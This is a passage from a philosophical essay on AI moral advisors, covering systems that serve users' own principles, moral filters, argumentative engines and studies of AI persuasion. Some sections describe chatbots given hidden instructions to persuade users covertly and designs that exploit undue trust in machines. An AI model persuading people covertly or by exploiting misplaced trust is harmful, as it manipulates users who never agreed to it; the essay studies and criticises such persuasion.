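The second person is like Huck on Bennett's reading. The last two are easier to overlook. Helping someone act on good principles can make her behave worse, for example if she applies a sensible rule too rigidly and most of her lapses are acts of mercy. Helping someone act on bad principles can make him behave better if, like Ron, he would behave even worse without them.

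The formula counts every act equally, which is a serious simplification, because years of returning borrowed tools would not make up for returning Jim to slavery. It also assumes that *p* and *q* stay fixed as *c* rises, but a real system would probably change both. The facts it supplies could raise *p* for someone with good principles and might lower it for someone with bad ones, since a better-informed slave hunter catches more people.

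The system also would not remove lapses at random. Suppose that out of 100 choices, a man follows his principles in 60 and is right in 24 of them, so *p* is 0.4. Of the other 40, he makes 20 out of temptation and is right in 2, and makes 20 out of sympathy and is right in 18, so *q* is 0.5. He acts rightly 44 times in all. Now suppose a system prevents 20 of these lapses and *p* stays at 0.4. The total falls to 42 if the system prevents 10 lapses of each kind, rises to 50 if it prevents only those made out of temptation, and falls to 34 if it prevents only those made out of sympathy.

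A system that could tell temptation from sympathy would therefore be much safer. But by the man's principles, both are failures to do what he ought, and Huck described his sympathy as weakness. A designer could have the system check who would gain from the lapse. If the user would gain, the system would help him resist, and if someone else would, it would ask him to think again. The test is crude, because the mother who sends the doctor away is also acting for someone else's sake. Still, it would have kept the system from pushing Huck to speak.

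### Having a principle and having a reason

A defender could reply that the system never told Huck to turn Jim in, since its advice always begins "if these are your principles".

But a user who holds the principles will naturally drop the "if". *A Problem for the Unity of Normativity* gives an example of what can go wrong. If you want to poison your wealthy aunt, you ought to use cyanide. You do want to poison her. It seems to follow that you ought to give her cyanide, but you plainly ought not to.

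The philosopher John Broome's solution is to change what the "ought" covers. These two statements look similar:

- If you hold principle P, then you ought to do *x*.
- You ought to make it the case that, if you hold P, you do *x*.

If you hold P, the first reading implies that you ought to do *x*, but the second doesn't, because you could also comply with it by giving up P. Philosophers call the second reading "wide-scope" because the "ought" governs the whole conditional. It requires only that Huck not go on believing that he must return Jim while failing to do so. He could satisfy it by reporting Jim or by deciding that nobody can own a person.

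Even the wide-scope version may give him no reason to do either. Broome (2007), in *Is rationality normative?*, accepts that rationality requires people to intend what they believe they ought to do, but asks whether they have any reason to do what rationality requires. A requirement alone doesn't show that they do, since someone can know that Catholicism requires people to abstain from meat on Fridays and still wonder whether they have any reason to abstain.

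Broome points out that people can miss a reason without being irrational. If the fish on your plate contains salmonella, you have a reason not to eat it, but you may be perfectly rational in eating it if nothing looks wrong. This counts against defining rationality as responding correctly to reasons, which would put a reason behind every rational requirement. Rationality could instead mean responding to the reasons you *believe* you have, but people can be mistaken about those, as Huck was. Broome finds no satisfactory argument that rational requirements give people reasons, though he is inclined to think they do and calls himself agnostic. In a 2005 paper that Broome discusses, Niko Kolodny concludes that they don't.

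If Flora has a reason not to order the roast beef, it probably comes from the harm to cattle or the climate. Her principle may help her notice that reason and act on it, but if eating beef is wrong, it was wrong before she adopted the principle. A supportive system's advice therefore points to real reasons when the user's principles are sound, but may only help the user be consistent when they aren't.

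This matters for how a system words its advice. A user who is told "Given your principles, you ought to report him" may overlook the condition. It would be more accurate to say, "It is inconsistent to hold this principle, apply it this way and keep quiet. Which do you want to change?"

### Moral filters

Giubilini and Savulescu accept that their advisor would work equally well for a saint and a psychopath, and they propose "moral filters" that limit which principles the system will serve. A panel of moral experts would help choose the limits. For example, the software might give no advice about killing or stealing, while otherwise serving the widest possible range of views.

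*Beyond Ethical Alignment* objects that choosing which principles to filter out already takes a stance on right and wrong. The design was supposed to avoid the disagreement between moral systems, but the filter reintroduces it. Giubilini and Savulescu anticipated this objection, arguing that filters don't require a theory of whether morality is objective. Liberal societies already enforce tolerance and the protection of life, even against people who reject them, for the practical reason that people with different views have to live together.

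Their reply shows that a designer can install a filter without settling the philosophy of morality, but a ban on helping murderers is still a moral position, and designers should admit this. A filter that blocks help with murder still leaves thousands of other questions to the user, so the design stays mostly neutral. The more serious problem is that a filter might miss the principles that cause the harm.

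The filter would not have caught Huck's mistaken principles. Under Missouri law, helping Jim escape was a form of stealing. A panel of respectable experts from Huck's town would have stopped the system from advising him to hide Jim, but would have let it advise him to return Jim as lost property, which his conscience was already urging. Giubilini and Savulescu concede that killing and stealing are sometimes right, but say that a user who gets no advice in such rare cases is no worse off than without the system. That is true only if the system gives no advice on either option. If it blocks advice to help Jim but gives advice on turning him in, Huck is worse off than if he had never used it.

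Filters also miss much ordinary wrongdoing. *Beyond Ethical Alignment* gives "maximise the suffering of others" as an inadmissible principle, but hardly anyone holds it. Many more people have believed that a wife should obey her husband, or that a family should disown a son who marries outside the faith. A filter that bans only killing and stealing would let a system help people act on either belief. A stricter filter would block these beliefs, but the stricter it gets, the more the system serves its designers' principles instead of the user's.

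A filter is worth having because it stops the system from raising *c* in a small class of choices where mistakes would be terrible, even though it does nothing about the remaining choices.

### Advice the user doesn't want

Giubilini and Savulescu also reply that unwelcome advice, such as telling the utilitarian to give away half her income, can lead a user to revise a bad principle. They distinguish two kinds of reflective equilibrium that might result. In the *narrow* kind, a person makes her judgements and principles cohere within one moral outlook, for instance by adopting a milder utilitarianism that requires her to give only what she can without much sacrifice. In the *wide* kind, she also weighs her outlook against rival ones, and may abandon it.

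The reply works best for someone whose reactions are better than her principles and who takes those reactions seriously. Huck meets only the first condition. He treats his reluctance as a defect, and when he can't reconcile it with what he believes, he gives up his morality instead of revising it. Bennett thinks Huck can't imagine any morality except the one his society taught him.

Clarke disagrees, which affects what a system could have done for Huck. Abolitionists regularly crossed the river from Illinois, and Huck knows the word well enough to fear being called one. He also strongly disapproves of sales that separate enslaved families, and Miss Watson had been planning to sell Jim far from his wife and children. Huck had also promised Jim not to tell anyone. So he already held beliefs that counted against turning Jim in, and a system that knew all of them could have pointed out the conflict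 using only his own principles. It might not have succeeded, though, since Bennett suspects that promises to slaves didn't count in Huck's morality.

People can also resolve a conflict in the wrong way. Late in the novel, Jim gives up a chance to escape so that a doctor can treat Tom, who has a bullet in his leg. This isn't how Huck expects a black man to behave, and he concludes that Jim must be "white inside". As Clarke explains, this conclusion lets Huck justify freeing Jim without giving up his belief that other black people are inferior and may be enslaved. It makes his beliefs more coherent, so a program that checked only for coherence would record it as progress.

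Others change their feelings instead. Bennett's third example is Jonathan Edwards, an eighteenth-century preacher who believed that God justly condemns people to eternal torment. Edwards taught that the saints in heaven will feel no pity when they see the damned suffer, because they will know that God has none. Advice based on Edwards's principles would not have bothered him, so it would have given him no reason to reconsider them. The same is true of Klincewicz's John, whose idea of fairness leaves out Chinese people.

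Giubilini and Savulescu say that the process improves only people who already have some basic commitment to being moral. Edwards had that commitment, so it isn't enough. A person also needs to encounter something that her principles don't already explain away. For Owen, it was watching a man die in a gas attack. A system could provide some of this by telling her how other people see the case or how a rule affects people. Giubilini and Savulescu would also allow their advisor to report what admired moral leaders did in similar situations, and perhaps to persuade. The more it does this, the less it takes the user's principles as given. A system could also ask questions and let her find the conflict herself.

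A user can't give the system a list of her bad principles to ignore because, as Bennett observes, nobody can coherently call a principle she accepts bad, just as she can't coherently call one of her own beliefs false. But she can be confident that some of her principles are mistaken without knowing which, and she can tell the system in advance what would make her suspicious. For example, she might ask it to tell her whenever she has broken the same rule several times for someone else's sake. That would give her a reason to re-examine the rule, though the fault might turn out to lie in her sympathies.

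### Serving people who disagree

Thoughtful people disagree about abortion, eating meat, how much to give to charity and what children owe their parents. No company or government has the standing to settle these questions for everyone. The liberal case for supportive systems is that building a tool for people of many outlooks therefore respects them more than building one that promotes its makers' views. Some users will act worse because of the tool, just as some people use a public library to strengthen bad opinions, but the argument doesn't require it to make everyone better.

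This is a good argument for not banning such systems, but a weaker one for building a system that serves a particular principle, because tolerating a view is different from helping someone act on it. A liberal state may let a father teach his daughters that they must obey their future husbands, but it doesn't follow that anyone should give him a machine that notices when he is softening and helps him stay firm.

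It also matters who is harmed by a mistake. If Flora is wrong about quinoa, she misses a meal she would have enjoyed. If a man gives away too much of his own money, most of the harm falls on him. The liberal case is strong for choices like these, but much weaker when the harm falls on someone who never agreed to it, as it would have fallen on Jim. A designer could therefore have the system help freely in matters that mainly concern the user and raise more questions as the stakes for other people increase. This won't settle every case, since people disagree about who counts as affected, and Flora's friends may include the cattle.

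The liberal case covers only reasonable disagreement, so much also depends on what counts as reasonable. In Huck's Missouri, respectable opinion regarded slaveholders as reasonable, while mobs sometimes lynched abolitionists. A designer who takes the limits of reasonable disagreement from local opinion will sometimes exclude the people who are right. It might be better to test whether someone could defend the principle to the people it burdens, though that also takes moral judgement.

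### Realism, relativism and pluralism

All these replies rely on judgements about which principles are bad. A designer may therefore seem to have to decide what makes a moral principle true or false, and the main views on that question have different implications for the design.

*Moral realism* holds that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. If so, a user's principles can be false, and the objection from bad principles applies in full. But designers may also be wrong about which principles are true. Realism therefore gives them a reason to make principles easy to revise and to avoid locking anyone into a view, rather than a reason to replace the user's principles with the ones they believe are true.

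*Moral relativism* holds that moral claims are true only relative to a culture or group. It usually doesn't support letting everyone follow their own principles, though people often assume it does. If the group sets the standard, an individual can still get it wrong, and the system should take its principles from her community instead of from her. The system would then tell Huck to report Jim. A more radical view holds that an act is right for a person whenever her own principles require it. This would fully justify the supportive design, because nobody's basic principles could be wrong and the step from "you hold P" to "you ought to do *x*" would be valid. But it also implies that Huck did wrong by protecting Jim, which is a strong reason to reject it.

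*Moral pluralism* holds that there are several genuine values, such as loyalty, fairness and kindness, and that they can conflict with no single correct ranking. Of the views about morality, pluralism fits the design best. If Flora ranks her promise to her sister above the climate and her friend ranks them the opposite way, both may be acting rightly, and each needs advice based on her own ranking. In such cases the user's principles may even help determine what she has reason to do, because the values alone leave more than one option open. But pluralism doesn't make every principle acceptable. "Some people are property" is not a ranking of genuine values, so a pluralist still needs filters.

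A supportive system can operate without any of these theories because it works out what a set of principles implies, which is the same whether or not the principles are objectively true. Lu (2026) makes a related point in *Meta-ethics and AI*, that current AI ethics in general raises few new questions about the nature of morality because it reflects the principles of designers and sometimes of users. Giubilini and Savulescu reject relativism, and describe serving each user's own principles as a practical first step towards a less relativistic advisor.

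The objection doesn't need a theory either. Bennett uses "bad morality" to mean only a morality whose principles he deeply disapproves of, and he expects his readers to share his disapproval of slavery and genocide, as both relativists and realists can. A designer still has to judge which principles are decent enough to help people follow. This is an ordinary moral judgement, like the one that divided abolitionists from slaveholders, and the designer could get it wrong.

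## Systems that argue for moral conclusions

A designer who judges that a user's principle is wrong could build a system that tries to change the user's mind, rather than one that serves the principle or refuses to. Klincewicz proposed such a machine in 2016 to help with the Moral Lag Problem, his name for everything that keeps people from being as moral as they could or should be.

The machine would reason from an established moral theory, such as Kant's ethics, utilitarianism or John Rawls's theory of justice. A user could ask whether to report something to the authorities and get a definite yes or no, with an argument for it. Klincewicz warned that building the machine would take a massive amount of research, which might never happen. Current language models can write such an argument in seconds. The remaining questions are whether the argument would work and whether anyone should use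 it on people.

### John and the police officer

Klincewicz developed the proposal as a criticism of Savulescu and Maslen's design, and he uses John as a test case. John grew up among racist parents, friends and neighbours. Klincewicz allows that if John's bias were unconscious, more information might lead him to report the officer who abused a Chinese man. But John might instead know that he keeps quiet because he thinks Chinese people count for less.

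Then each part of Savulescu and Maslen's system fails. The environment monitor tells John that the victim is Chinese and that this is morally relevant, and John takes it as confirmation that he needn't report anything. When the prompter points out that the officer is breaking the law, John finds an excuse for the officer. Klincewicz compares John to the mob in Duluth, Minnesota, that carried out a lynching in 1920 even though police officers had told them it was a crime. If the adviser recommends reporting the officer in the name of fairness, John can reply that fairness doesn't cover the victim.

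An argument is supposed to make this harder. Klincewicz doesn't write one out, but it might go like this:

1. It is wrong for a police officer to abuse anyone who has done nothing to deserve it.
2. This officer abused a man who had done nothing to deserve it.
3. Someone who sees a serious wrong and can easily report it ought to do so.
4. Therefore John ought to report the officer.

John can ignore a bare recommendation without deciding what is wrong with it, but to resist the argument he has to reject a premise. He disagrees with the first, because it applies to "anyone". He would have to say that Chinese people are an exception, and then someone could ask him why.

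Klincewicz concedes that John would probably still side with his racist beliefs, or go on believing both things. But he claims that John would at least know that his racism conflicts with ethical theory, and might trust the machine more than his own beliefs.

The first gain is real but modest. Klincewicz's claim that John could no longer simply rationalise the abuse away seems too strong, since a man who can exempt Chinese people from fairness can also exempt them from premise 1. Kant himself expressed racist views while teaching that we must treat humanity in every person as an end. The second gain doesn't come from the argument. If John acts because he trusts the machine, the instruction "report him" without any argument might have worked just as well.

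### What the engine takes for granted

The engine needs defensible premises and a way to choose among moral theories. The choice of theory makes little difference in John's case, because the officer is in the wrong under nearly all of them. It matters more if John asks whether he may break a promise to visit his mother so that he can spend the day at a food bank, where he would do more good. The answer might well be yes from a utilitarian engine and no from a Kantian one.

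Klincewicz suggests that the engine could use all the theories at once, use the one closest to John's own outlook, or follow some other non-arbitrary reason that guided its engineers. Using them all does not settle the question when the theories disagree. If the engine uses the closest theory, John is more likely to accept the premises, but the verdict then depends on the outlook he started with, which is the fault Klincewicz found in Savulescu and Maslen's design. If the engineers choose, someone has to explain why they are entitled to pick the conclusion. They could defend a verdict against police abuse by pointing to the law and to very wide agreement, but they could not defend a verdict on eating meat that way.

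The user also has to respond to reasons. Klincewicz says his engine probably wouldn't have stopped the mob in Duluth. The engine is for people who care about morality and can follow an argument, but haven't been persuaded by facts and reminders.

### Arguing from the user's own premises

A system that argues from what the user already believes may look like a supportive system that gives longer explanations. Suppose Flora believes that causing needless suffering is wrong, that chickens on factory farms suffer, and that she can eat well without eating them. A system that shows her what follows from these beliefs helps her work out her own view.

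But Flora also believes that it is unkind to refuse food someone has cooked for her and that her family's recipes are worth keeping. A system could use these beliefs to argue that she should eat her grandmother's chicken. Most people believe enough different things to supply an argument for either side of an ordinary question. A supportive system would tell Flora what all her beliefs imply, including where they conflict, whereas an arguing system starts with a conclusion and looks through her beliefs for a way to reach it.

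The two systems might produce the same paragraph about chickens and differ only when Flora disagrees. A supportive system would then ask which of her beliefs she wants to give up, while an arguing system would try another argument. If none of her beliefs led to the conclusion, the arguing system would have to add a premise of its own, as it does with John, and would no longer be helping her act on her principles.

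The philosopher Thomas Mitchell argues that tailoring arguments to different audiences can mislead people, even when the persuasion is purely rational. Suppose a system gives Flora an argument about animal suffering and gives her brother, who doesn't care about animals, one about the climate. Both arguments may be sound. But if the system selected each one because its recipient was unlikely to object, neither of them has heard the considerations most likely to change their mind back.

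### Persuasion and manipulation

The main moral objection to the engine is that it is paternalistic, meaning that it interferes with people against their will for their own good. Klincewicz takes the objection seriously because some kinds of interference are more serious than others. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin observed that a seat-belt law barely burdens a driver, while a ban on mountain climbing could take away something central to a climber's idea of who he is. Moral beliefs can be central in the same way, and John's racist beliefs may be.

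Paternalism is a slightly odd charge here, because the person who most needs John to report the officer is the man the officer abused, and stopping people from harming others isn't usually paternalism. But the engine is also meant to improve John's thinking. Bondy (2024) argues that if rational persuasion is ever paternalistic, it is because it interferes with how people find things out in order to improve what they know.

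Klincewicz replies that coercion takes away John's say in who he is, while persuasion leaves the decision to him. He accepts that people can also manipulate each other with reasons, an account he borrows from Tsai's *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism* (2014). A manipulator might reduce a listener's chance to weigh the reasons by choosing ones that play on his neuroses, flooding him with relevant information so that he can't think, or stressing some facts while deliberately leaving out others.

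Tsai thinks offering reasons can be paternalistic even without such tricks. This happens when the speaker distrusts the other person's ability to decide, conveys that distrust, and intervenes in the other person's business. Klincewicz answers that the engine can't distrust John because, like a thermostat, it has no attitudes. This is a poor answer because the engineers who built the engine do have attitudes, just as the people who write a form letter do. John could reasonably resent them if they thought he would never reach the right view by himself.

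Klincewicz's other answer, that the engine invites John to think about something he might never have considered otherwise, is better. In *The Ethics of Persuasion*, Galley (2026) goes further and treats offering people reasons on moral matters as an essential way of recognising them as rational agents. On this view, arguing with John shows him more respect than quietly adjusting his settings.

Klincewicz, however, relies on more than reasons. He cites evidence that people sometimes trust automated systems more than they should, and he says that a well-designed engine can exploit this trust to persuade people like John. It would be fairly harmless if John only listened to a machine when he wouldn't listen to a neighbour, because he could still judge the argument for himself. But Klincewicz also hopes that John will follow the machine over his own beliefs. If John does so because he overrates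 the machine, he isn't responding to the argument, and a bad argument would have worked as well. By Klincewicz's own distinction, an engine built to produce this effect is manipulating him.

In a note, Klincewicz adds that anyone who uses the engine has at least tacitly agreed to its advice. But someone can agree to hear advice without agreeing to a design that makes it more convincing than it deserves to be. Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, offers a useful "sunlight test". A method of persuasion fails the test if it works only while the listener doesn't know about it. If John learned from a notice on his screen that the engineers had cultivated his undue trust, their method would probably stop working.

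Breakey's own example is a conversation about abortion. Anna, who is strongly pro-choice, knows some facts about fetal development that might make Bob doubt her view. She thinks he would be wrong to doubt it, so she leaves them out. Everything she says is true, and she sincerely believes her conclusion. Breakey argues that she still wrongs Bob, because he wants to decide on all the evidence he would find relevant and hasn't agreed to let her filter it.

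Breakey allows two excuses for one-sided argument, and neither fits an AI well. A speaker with little time may leave out objections to make room for her main points, but a chatbot can always write another paragraph. Nobody expects a salesperson or a lawyer to present both sides, but people who use a chatbot for recipes and tax forms may well expect it to be impartial about morality too. So an arguing system should say which conclusion it is arguing for and volunteer the best evidence against it. *Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect*, a reply to Tsai, suggests that the system also shouldn't go against the person's will, which the paper holds is what makes objectionable persuasion wrong. On that view, a system does Flora no wrong by trying to talk her into vegetarianism if she has asked it to.

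### Do the reasons do the work?

Klincewicz expected both the argument and people's trust in the machine to make a difference. Experiments can now separate the two, though the first well-known one did not. In December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl asked it whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five (*ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, 2023). It produced arguments sometimes for and sometimes against the sacrifice, depending on the wording.

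They then showed one of these answers to people who had to judge a dilemma in which a runaway trolley would kill five people. In one version, someone could switch the trolley to a track where it would kill one person. In the other, someone could push a large stranger off a bridge to stop it. People's judgements followed whichever advice they had read, and in the bridge case the advice reversed the majority view. This happened whether or not people knew that the advice came from ChatGPT. Even so, 80% thought they would have made the same judgement without the advice.

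Krügel and colleagues recruited 1,851 people but analysed only the 767 who could correctly say who had advised them and what the advice was. These were probably the most attentive readers, so the effect may differ in size for other people. Every participant also received advice with an argument, so the experiment can't show what the argument added.

Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, tested how advice affects people's answers to everyday dilemmas. In one dilemma, someone has agreed to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200 and then finds that it would sell for $300 online. In the first experiment, 189 people read four sentences of advice on each of six dilemmas. Those who read altruistic advice gave answers about 13 points more altruistic, on a 100-point scale, than those who read selfish advice. People rated a human philosopher as a more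 reliable adviser than ChatGPT, but whether the advice was labelled as the philosopher's or ChatGPT's made no detectable difference to how much it changed their answers.

In the second experiment, 490 people began by asking a chatbot for advice on problems of their choice. It gave some of them useless answers, such as suggesting daily interpretive dance to deal with lazy teammates. These people rated the chatbot far lower than the others did, but its later advice on a moral dilemma persuaded both groups about equally. In the third experiment, recommendations with good reasons persuaded people no more than recommendations with none, and absurd reasons may have made recommendations less persuasive.

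These results count against both parts of Klincewicz's case, since neither trust in the machine nor a good argument made its advice more persuasive. Landes and colleagues think that people accept advice that seems good enough. But anyone can think of the reason for keeping a promise to an uncle, so the argument added little. John can't so easily think of a reason to include Chinese people among those who count morally, and an argument might do more to persuade him. The finding about trust also fits the University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice*, which describes research by Myers and Everett in which people distrusted artificial moral advisers, especially utilitarian ones.

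Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, came closer to Klincewicz's design by having the machine argue against each person's answer. They asked 56 people aged 19 to 28 and 74 people aged 65 to 83 to judge the two trolley cases. Each participant then watched a recording of ChatGPT producing an argument for the opposite answer, read it aloud and judged again. About 32% changed their answer in the switch case and 37% in the bridge case.

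About 40% of the older people changed sides in each case, compared with 23% and 32% of the younger ones, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Among older people in the bridge case, those who changed sides had lower scores on most of the cognitive tests. People were also more likely to change sides if they had found the judgement difficult, but their general trust in AI made no detectable difference. The experiment had no group that answered twice without being given an argument, so some people might have changed sides anyway, as happened in the studies of kidney patients. Because the machine opposed whatever people had said first, the number who changed their minds doesn't measure whether their judgements got better, as Tamura and colleagues acknowledge.

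### Talking with a model that has an outlook

A single counterargument may wear off by the next day. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* tested longer exposure, using versions of GPT-4o with either deontological or utilitarian principles. Participants discussed twenty dilemmas about harming someone. In ten of them, the harm brings about a greater good, so the two outlooks conflict. In the other ten it doesn't, and both outlooks reject it. The study used a method that turns these answers into two scores:

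utilitarian score = share of harms rejected when they do no greater good − share rejected when they do

deontological score = share of harms rejected when they do a greater good ÷ (1 − utilitarian score)

Someone who rejects nine of the ten pointless harms and five of the ten useful ones has a utilitarian score of 0.4 and a deontological score of 0.5 ÷ 0.6, or about 0.83. The two scores can rise separately, so researchers can see which outlook has changed.

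In the first experiment, 124 people answered the dilemmas alone, discussed them with one of the models a week later, and answered them alone again two weeks after that. Each model raised the score for its own outlook and left the other score roughly unchanged. Right after the conversations, the two groups differed by a *d* of 0.90 on the deontological score and 0.98 on the utilitarian one. Two weeks later, the differences were still substantial, at 0.53 and 0.73.

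The study concludes that people had internalised the models' arguments. That may be right, but the final test used the same twenty dilemmas that participants had discussed with the model. Someone who remembered settling on "no" for a case could repeat the answer without having changed her outlook. New dilemmas would have been a better test.

A second experiment, with 274 Americans, tested for political effects. After discussing the dilemmas, or answering them alone, participants rated eleven policies as if their local government were considering them. The deontological model raised people's deontological scores, which in turn lowered their stated willingness to vote for all eleven policies. The utilitarian model had no such effect. People seem to have become warier of approving anything new, rather than moving towards one political side, since the policies included abortion freedom, mandatory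 vaccination, firearm restrictions and a measure on interrogating terrorists.

People rated imaginary proposals, so the study doesn't show effects on real decisions. The estimates also cover only the part of the effect that passed through people's moral scores, which is weaker evidence than a plain difference in support between the groups. Still, neither model had mentioned any of the policies. A designer who gives a chatbot a fixed moral outlook may therefore build a system that argues for that outlook without meaning to, because the chatbot does so whenever it explains its advice.

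### Against debaters and fundraisers

AI models are very good at persuading people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared several leading models with human persuaders in nearly 19,000 conversations with 6,923 people. In most of the experiments, the persuader argued for one of ten positions on British policy. The table shows how much the human persuaders changed people's agreement, compared with a neutral chat, and how much further the AI moved them.

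| Human persuaders | Their effect (percentage points) | AI's lead (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The debaters after coaching with the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters had chosen the topics themselves and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. The AI's advantage seems to come mainly from how much it writes. It replied almost instantly with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write an average of 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters.

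In a separate experiment, talking with an AI also led people to give more real money to charity. They could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking with either Claude Opus 4.6 or canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers increased the average gift by about 7p and the AI by about 21p. AI advice produced no such increase in the experiment with the £97 lottery prize, but nobody had told that AI to raise money, and giving up part of £1 is much easier than giving up part of £97.

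Most of the effect faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed people again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect among those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the charity conversations, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. Lasting change would probably require a system to keep arguing its case over time.

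### Open and covert persuasion

A company might prefer to promote a moral view without telling its users. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested a political version with 3,160 people who had already used the researchers' chatbot for a month. For the next eight weeks, some participants had a chatbot that argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Others used the ordinary chatbot for those eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

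The covert campaign moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month, the covert campaign shifted support by about 1 percentage point, well within the margin of error, and the open conversation shifted it by about 21. The covert chatbot had few chances to argue. It raised the subject in only about 3.4% of conversations, usually briefly, and 40% of its users never saw it do so. But users whose earlier conversations had offered more openings were no more persuaded, although they saw the argument more than twice as often.

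The difference seems to depend more on having a sustained conversation about the subject than on whether the user knows what the chatbot is trying to do. In a side experiment, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that had hidden instructions to present it favourably. This moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations, and 0.10 remained three weeks later. Timing also favoured the open conversation, since the researchers measured its effect immediately, while some of the covert arguments were weeks old.

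Users who talked with the covert chatbot rated it as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it. People in the open conversation could easily tell that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, but it persuaded them anyway. This helps honest designers, who can disclose a system's aim and still have it persuade people, but it also means that disclosure would protect users less than one might hope.

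### Changed opinions and better ones

An experiment can show that a machine changed people's opinions without showing that the new opinions were better. ChatGPT gave opposite answers to the trolley problem, and both answers swayed people, although at most one of the answers could have been right.

The policy experiments give another reason for caution. Across the groups of persuaders that Hackenburg and colleagues compared, the number of checkable factual claims per conversation predicted persuasion very well. The AI made about 37 such claims, or about 12 when it had to write like a human. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well, and people could barely tell when a persuader was saying false things. A machine this persuasive could use false claims to lead John to the right conclusion or someone else to a terrible one.

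This is close to Tsai's example of flooding someone with information, although a designer who only asks for an informative reply doesn't intend to overwhelm the listener, as Tsai's manipulator does. A designer who knows that volume persuades, and trains a system to produce more of it for that reason, is harder to excuse. Making the system write short replies at a human pace would give users more time to think but persuade fewer of them.

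To find out whether a system's arguments improve people's judgement, researchers would have to measure more than whether people agree with it. They could let a second, equally capable system answer the first one's argument, correct any false claims, and ask people a month later what they believe and why. If someone still holds her new view and can explain how she would answer its critics, the argument probably did more than pressure her into agreeing, and although she might still be wrong, she would be better able to discover it.

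Nobody in these experiments was much like John, but Klincewicz may have been too pessimistic about him. Among people who initially opposed the policy under discussion, 48% supported it after talking with Hackenburg and colleagues' AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with a human. Velez and colleagues also cite earlier research in which chatbots shifted deeply ingrained prejudices. If a machine got John to report the officer, this would help the man the officer abused, whatever John's reasons. But if John had merely gone along with a fluent machine, another one could persuade him to keep quiet next time.

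## Relying on a machine's moral advice

If John reports the officer only because a machine told him to, he is deferring to it. Moral deference means accepting a moral claim because someone or something else says so, without seeing the reasons for it. Howell (2012), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, imagines an app called Google Morals that would make this easy by answering moral questions that users type in. Few people mind depending on a phone to find their way around New York, but many feel that something would be wrong with relying on Google Morals, even if its answers were good. Philosophers disagree about what would be wrong with it, and some think the feeling is a mistake.

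### What a person misses by deferring

Suppose you ask a friend whether it is acceptable to eat meat. Hills (2013) points out in *Moral Testimony* that nobody objects if you trust your friend about whether animals can suffer, or if you listen to her moral arguments and assess them yourself. But it seems odd to believe that eating animals is wrong only because she says so. That reaction is puzzling, because if she is right and you have good reason to trust her, you have learned a moral truth.

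Hills thinks that someone who is given only an answer, without the reasons, still lacks moral understanding, which she describes as a set of abilities. A person who understands why it is wrong to read her brother's diary can follow an explanation of why, give one in her own words, and draw the conclusion from the reasons herself. She can also do this for similar cases, such as reading his messages.

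Understanding matters partly because the next case will be different. Hills also connects it with moral worth. A shopkeeper who gives the right change only because someone told him to does the right thing, but not for the reasons that make it right. The philosopher Philip Nickel takes a stricter view, quoted by O'Neill and colleagues, that morality requires people "to act from an understanding of moral claims", so an act done only because someone said to do it might not be a moral act.

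Hills thinks moral understanding is an ideal, but that not everyone should aim at it directly. She compares it with temperance. A temperate person stops after one glass of wine, but someone who knows he can't stop at one shouldn't drink at all. Similarly, some people improve by working out moral questions for themselves, while others would do better to find someone reliable and follow her instructions.

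Howell thinks the problem with deferring lies in the character of the person who defers. Someone who learns from a trusted friend that she ought to give a lot to the needy may know it and even do it. But she may feel no desire to give, and the belief may be unconnected to her other beliefs. Hills answers that a belief someone reaches alone can be just as isolated, and that trusting a good adviser may be a first step towards a more coherent outlook.

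### The case for asking

*In defense of moral testimony* (Sliwa, 2012) argues that nothing is wrong with moral deference in general, because ordinary moral advice depends on it. In one example, Susan's friends keep playing pranks on a new girl in their class and say they are only teasing. Susan can't tell whether it has become bullying, so she asks someone whose judgement she trusts. She has a motive to excuse her friends, and even if she knows she is biased, she can't tell from that how far to correct for it. Her adviser may also be better at telling teasing from bullying, which Sliwa thinks takes practice, like reading X-rays. If Susan keeps deliberating after she has her answer, she may only let her bias influence her again.

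Sliwa attributes the troubling cases to faults other than relying on advice. A man who phones a friend to ask whether he should ruin his suit to save a drowning child is alarming because he doesn't already know, but since he doesn't, he is right to ask. When someone asks a friend whether it is wrong to eat meat, the fault is in the method. Thoughtful people disagree about the question, and another, equally sensible friend might have given the opposite answer.

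Lewis (2019), in *A defense of the very idea of moral deference pessimism*, replies that examples like Susan's run into trouble however we fill in the details. The details do matter. If the adviser points out that the new girl has started eating lunch alone, Susan has new evidence and can judge for herself, but if he says only "Yes, that's bullying", she defers. Even then, deferring is better than letting the pranks continue while she improves her moral understanding. She did well to ask, as Sliwa says, but Hills is also right that she may not recognise the next case.

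### Facts, cases and principles

People can defer to a machine about at least three things. Flora might accept its answer on a fact, such as whether salmon has a smaller carbon footprint than beef. She might accept its answer on what one of her principles requires in a particular case, such as whether a farm that keeps its hens in crowded barns counts as a factory farm. Or she might accept its answer on which principles to hold, such as whether animals matter as much as people.

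The objections to deference hardly apply to deferring about facts. They are strongest against deferring about principles, because Flora would not understand why the principle was true, and because sensible people disagree about principles, which makes any single adviser unreliable. A supportive system isn't meant to give advice about principles.

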